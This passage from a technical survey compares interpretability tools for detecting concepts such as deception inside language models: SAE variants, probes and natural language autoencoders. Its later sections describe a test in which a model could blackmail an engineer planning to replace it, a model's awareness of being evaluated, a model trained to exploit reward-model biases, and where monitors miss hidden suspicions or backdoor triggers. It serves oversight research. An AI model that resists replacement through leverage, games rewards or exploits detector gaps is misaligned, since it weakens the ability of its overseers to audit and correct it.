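At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption score of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE with the same Top-k rule. On average, it needed one main latent per letter, and the ordinary SAE needed three. In a small model trained on children's stories, a general latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" once the SAE was wide enough to have a latent for that name. A much wider Matryoshka SAE also had latents for individual names, but its latent for female words had no such gaps.

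The costs were moderate. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

The nested errors protect a latent only from absorption by latents in later groups. More than half of the 65,536 latents are in the last group, where they take part in only one reconstruction and can absorb from one another as in any other SAE. First letters are very common, so their latents are probably in an early group. A latent for a rare kind of deception may well be in the last one, and the score of 0.05 would then be weak evidence that it avoids absorption.

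Detection also improves less than the fall in absorption would suggest. Bussmann and colleagues tested single-latent probes on 35 classification tasks, and Matryoshka SAEs beat ordinary Top-k SAEs at every L0 and all other designs at low L0. But Karvonen and colleagues found that the best single-latent probes overall came from ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, despite their poor absorption scores. Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant improvement from newer designs across 113 datasets.

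The best evidence on recall and precision together comes from synthetic data, where the true features are known. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1. They did worse at low L0, apparently because many of their latents never fired. Even their best F1 was well below that of the dense probes.

### Feature hedging

Small dictionaries cause some of the remaining errors. *Feature Hedging* describes how an SAE with too few latents to give two correlated features one each will mix part of one feature into the latent for the other. This happens because reconstructing both features roughly gives a lower error than reconstructing only one perfectly.

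In the two-feature example, an SAE with only one latent, pointing along f₀, fails to reconstruct f₁ on 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting the latent to f₀ + 0.24 f₁ (rescaled to length 1) lowers the error to 0.038, the minimum for a single direction. In the paper's experiment with the same frequencies, the trained latent's component along the second feature was about a quarter of its component along the first.

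Hedging and absorption distort a latent in different ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What rewards it | Lower activity | Lower reconstruction error |
| Where it appears in the general latent | Encoder only | Encoder and decoder alike |
| Component of f₁ in the general encoder, if f₁ is nested in f₀ | Negative | Positive |
| Gets worse when the SAE is | Wider | Narrower |

In a detector, hedging mostly causes errors other than gaps. The tilted latent fires at 0.97 on f₀ and at 1.20 on f₀ + f₁, so it has no gap. But if f₁ can also occur alone, the latent fires at 0.23 on it, which is a false positive at a threshold of zero. When two features tend to exclude each other, the latent instead takes on a negative component of the other feature, so it fires more weakly when both are present, which could cause a miss at a higher threshold.

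To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. They then measured how far the old latents' decoder directions had moved along those of the new latents, compared with movement along random directions. They used decoders because absorption by a new latent would leave the old general latent's decoder unchanged. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536.

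So a user can't avoid absorption just by choosing a narrower SAE. The inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE are themselves narrow SAEs, so they hedge too. Absorption and hedging have opposite signs in the table, and *Feature Hedging* balances them by giving the inner groups less weight in the loss. With no weight on these groups, the SAE is an ordinary one and absorbs, while too much weight makes it hedge. In an experiment with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 roughly cancelled the two effects and produced a nearly perfect SAE.

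On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers trained SAEs with five nested groups, each weighted 0.75 times as much as the next larger one. These SAEs did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing and feature splitting, and still had good absorption scores. However, the best weight differs between features, and no single setting can remove both problems for all of them.

### Orthogonality penalties and tied weights

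Absorption makes the decoder directions of the general and specific latents more alike, so another approach is to penalise that similarity. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds the following term to the reconstruction loss:

μ Σ_{i<j} (d_i · d_j)²

It is 0 for the separate latents in the two-feature example and 0.5μ for the absorbing ones. A penalty of this form reduces absorption but does not eliminate it in an SAE with an L1 penalty. For a small degree of absorption δ, the L1 penalty falls by about 0.05λδ, because each of the 5% of inputs with both features needs about δ less activity. The orthogonality penalty rises by only about μδ². The total is lowest at

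δ ≈ 0.025 λ/μ

which is small but never zero. For a detector this may be good enough. If the two penalties have equal weight, the general latent fires at 0.975 instead of 1 on the inputs it would otherwise miss.

The drawback is that the penalty also pushes apart latents for concepts whose directions really are similar. *C²R* (2026) makes the related criticism that OrtSAE, an earlier method, risks destroying rare features by applying a uniform penalty to decoder weights. *C²R*'s own penalty depends on the latents' activations. Its mathematical argument relies on a condition that held for 88.1% of the pairs with absorption in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, and most of the exceptions had very little absorption. The two methods can also be combined.

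Whether an overlap penalty discourages absorption depends on which directions it compares. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between one latent's encoder direction and another's decoder direction, to discourage duplicate latents. In the two-feature example, this overlap is zero with separate latents, and it is also zero with absorption, since (f₀ − f₁) · (f₀ + f₁) = 0 and f₁ · f₀ = 0. The penalty alone would therefore not discourage absorption there. The top-level latents in that paper's SAEs must also reconstruct the input by themselves, much as in a Matryoshka SAE, which should help.

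A more direct approach is to tie the weights, so that each latent has the same encoder and decoder direction. The general latent's encoder then can't subtract f₁. When researchers repeated the four-feature synthetic experiment with tied weights, absorption disappeared and the SAE recovered every feature. A tied SAE also recovered the directions of ten features represented in nine dimensions, but its reconstruction was no longer perfect, because a tied encoder can't subtract the interference between overlapping features.

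Those experiments used an L1 penalty, and the argument doesn't hold under a Top-k rule. A tied SAE with k = 1 and the latents f₀ (general) and (f₀ + f₁)/√2 (specific) is a counterexample. On the input f₀, the latents score 1 and 0.71, so only the general one is active. On f₀ + f₁, they score 1 and 1.41, so only the specific one is active, even though f₀ is present. Both reconstructions are perfect. Tying the weights removes the subtraction in the encoder, but the latents still compete for the k active slots, which seems to contribute to much of the absorption in real Top-k SAEs.

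Tying doesn't prevent hedging either, since hedging changes both directions in the same way.

### Keeping a core of useful latents

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) try to find the latents that matter most to the language model and reuse them in new SAEs. They start from a trained Matryoshka SAE. For each latent in the smallest group, they multiply its activation by the rate at which the model's prediction error changes along the latent's decoder direction. They take the 99th percentile of the absolute value of this product over many tokens, rank the latents by it, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total. They copy the encoder directions of this set into the next SAE, keep them fixed, and start all other parameters from random values.

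After seven rounds, the core consisted of the 197 latents selected in both of the last two rounds. New SAEs built around this core scored better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench measures, and absorption was among the clearest improvements. But at the lowest L0 settings, automatic labels for the latents became much less accurate. Finding the core requires seven full training runs, although later SAEs can reuse it without repeating them.

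In the main version, the core latents don't count towards the limit on active latents. This removes much of the reason to switch them off, which could by itself explain the lower absorption. But the researchers also trained SAEs in which the core latents did count, and the results followed similar trends.

Freezing encoder directions is risky because absorption in a general latent occurs in its encoder. If the chosen direction is f₀ − f₁, freezing it also preserves the gap. The selection rule doesn't check for this. It also favours latents with a large effect on next-token prediction, so a core of 197 is unlikely to include latents for the rare behaviours that safety auditors look for.

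### Probes and generated examples

A dense probe is the obvious second detector for a concept that someone can name and label, but it also misses some cases, especially at strict thresholds and on unfamiliar kinds of input.

Labeled examples are often scarce, but a language model can write them on request. To find gaps, it is better to start from the concept than from the latent's own activating examples, which sensitivity tests use. It is also better to ask for examples in many different settings, such as deception about code, about money, in Serbian and in a game.

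A few examples per setting are enough to reveal a complete gap, where the latent never fires. If a latent misses 20% of instances at random, the chance that it misses all five examples of a given setting is 0.03%. Across 40 settings, the chance of this happening at least once is about 1.3%. Five misses out of five are therefore a strong sign that something specific to the setting stops the latent from firing, and the test needs only 200 texts. The test can't establish that recall is high, which takes many more examples per setting, or reveal gaps in settings that nobody thought of. Generated texts about lying may also differ from what happens inside a model when the model itself lies.

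### Descriptions in words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, use neither latents nor labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build each NLA from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the activation reconstructor, estimates the vector from the description alone.

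Both copies first learn from summaries of texts written by Claude, after which they explain 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the vector, which raises this to 60–80%. The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or readable. However, rewording or translating them had little effect on the reconstruction, so the two copies are probably not using a hidden code.

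An NLA has no fixed list of concepts, so no general latent can be switched off and no label can be wrong. But it can still omit a concept, because the description has limited space and training favours whatever improves the reconstruction most. Something similar to absorption could also happen in words. For example, "inventing a simulation result" implies deception without naming it, so a reader would understand but a search for "deception" would find nothing. For their study of evaluation awareness, the researchers had a language model grade the descriptions, and its verdicts matched those of two of the authors on 97% of 186 examples.

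The clearest known miss comes from a test in which a model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and has the chance to blackmail him. In some transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test. The NLA's descriptions indicated this suspicion in fewer transcripts than the model's own text did. One reason is that the researchers read descriptions for only 50 random tokens from responses of several thousand. But the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement didn't mention the suspicion either. If an NLA can miss a suspicion that the model is writing down, then finding none in its descriptions is weak evidence that the model has no unwritten suspicion.

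Its positive findings are more convincing. The NLA indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it. The NLA also indicated awareness in two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the results in the expected direction. These findings don't measure recall, because nobody knows how often the model was actually aware.

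An NLA's output also depends on the layer it is applied to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, as in the earlier auditing game. With an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network, the agents could identify the cause of the model's behavior without seeing any training data. The output of an NLA for a layer two thirds of the way through included individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

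An SAE trained on the same general text had a similar gap. It had latents for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model bias, and giving agents the SAE didn't reliably help them. The SAE's training text contained none of the documents from which the model had learned about these biases, so it is more likely that the SAE never learned a latent for the general concept than that the specific latents absorbed it.

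NLAs also make false statements, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme of a text are more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. A verbalizer may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor that a linear method can detect.

A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation vector, so a user can ask directly whether the model is being deceptive. In the same study, rewording the question shifted the scores by up to 10%, and the oracles sometimes gave confident but made-up answers based on a cue in the question.

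Compute also limits NLAs. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation vector, so running it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Probes and SAEs need little enough compute to run on far more text, so auditors may still need them to choose where to apply the NLA, even though they miss some instances of a concept.
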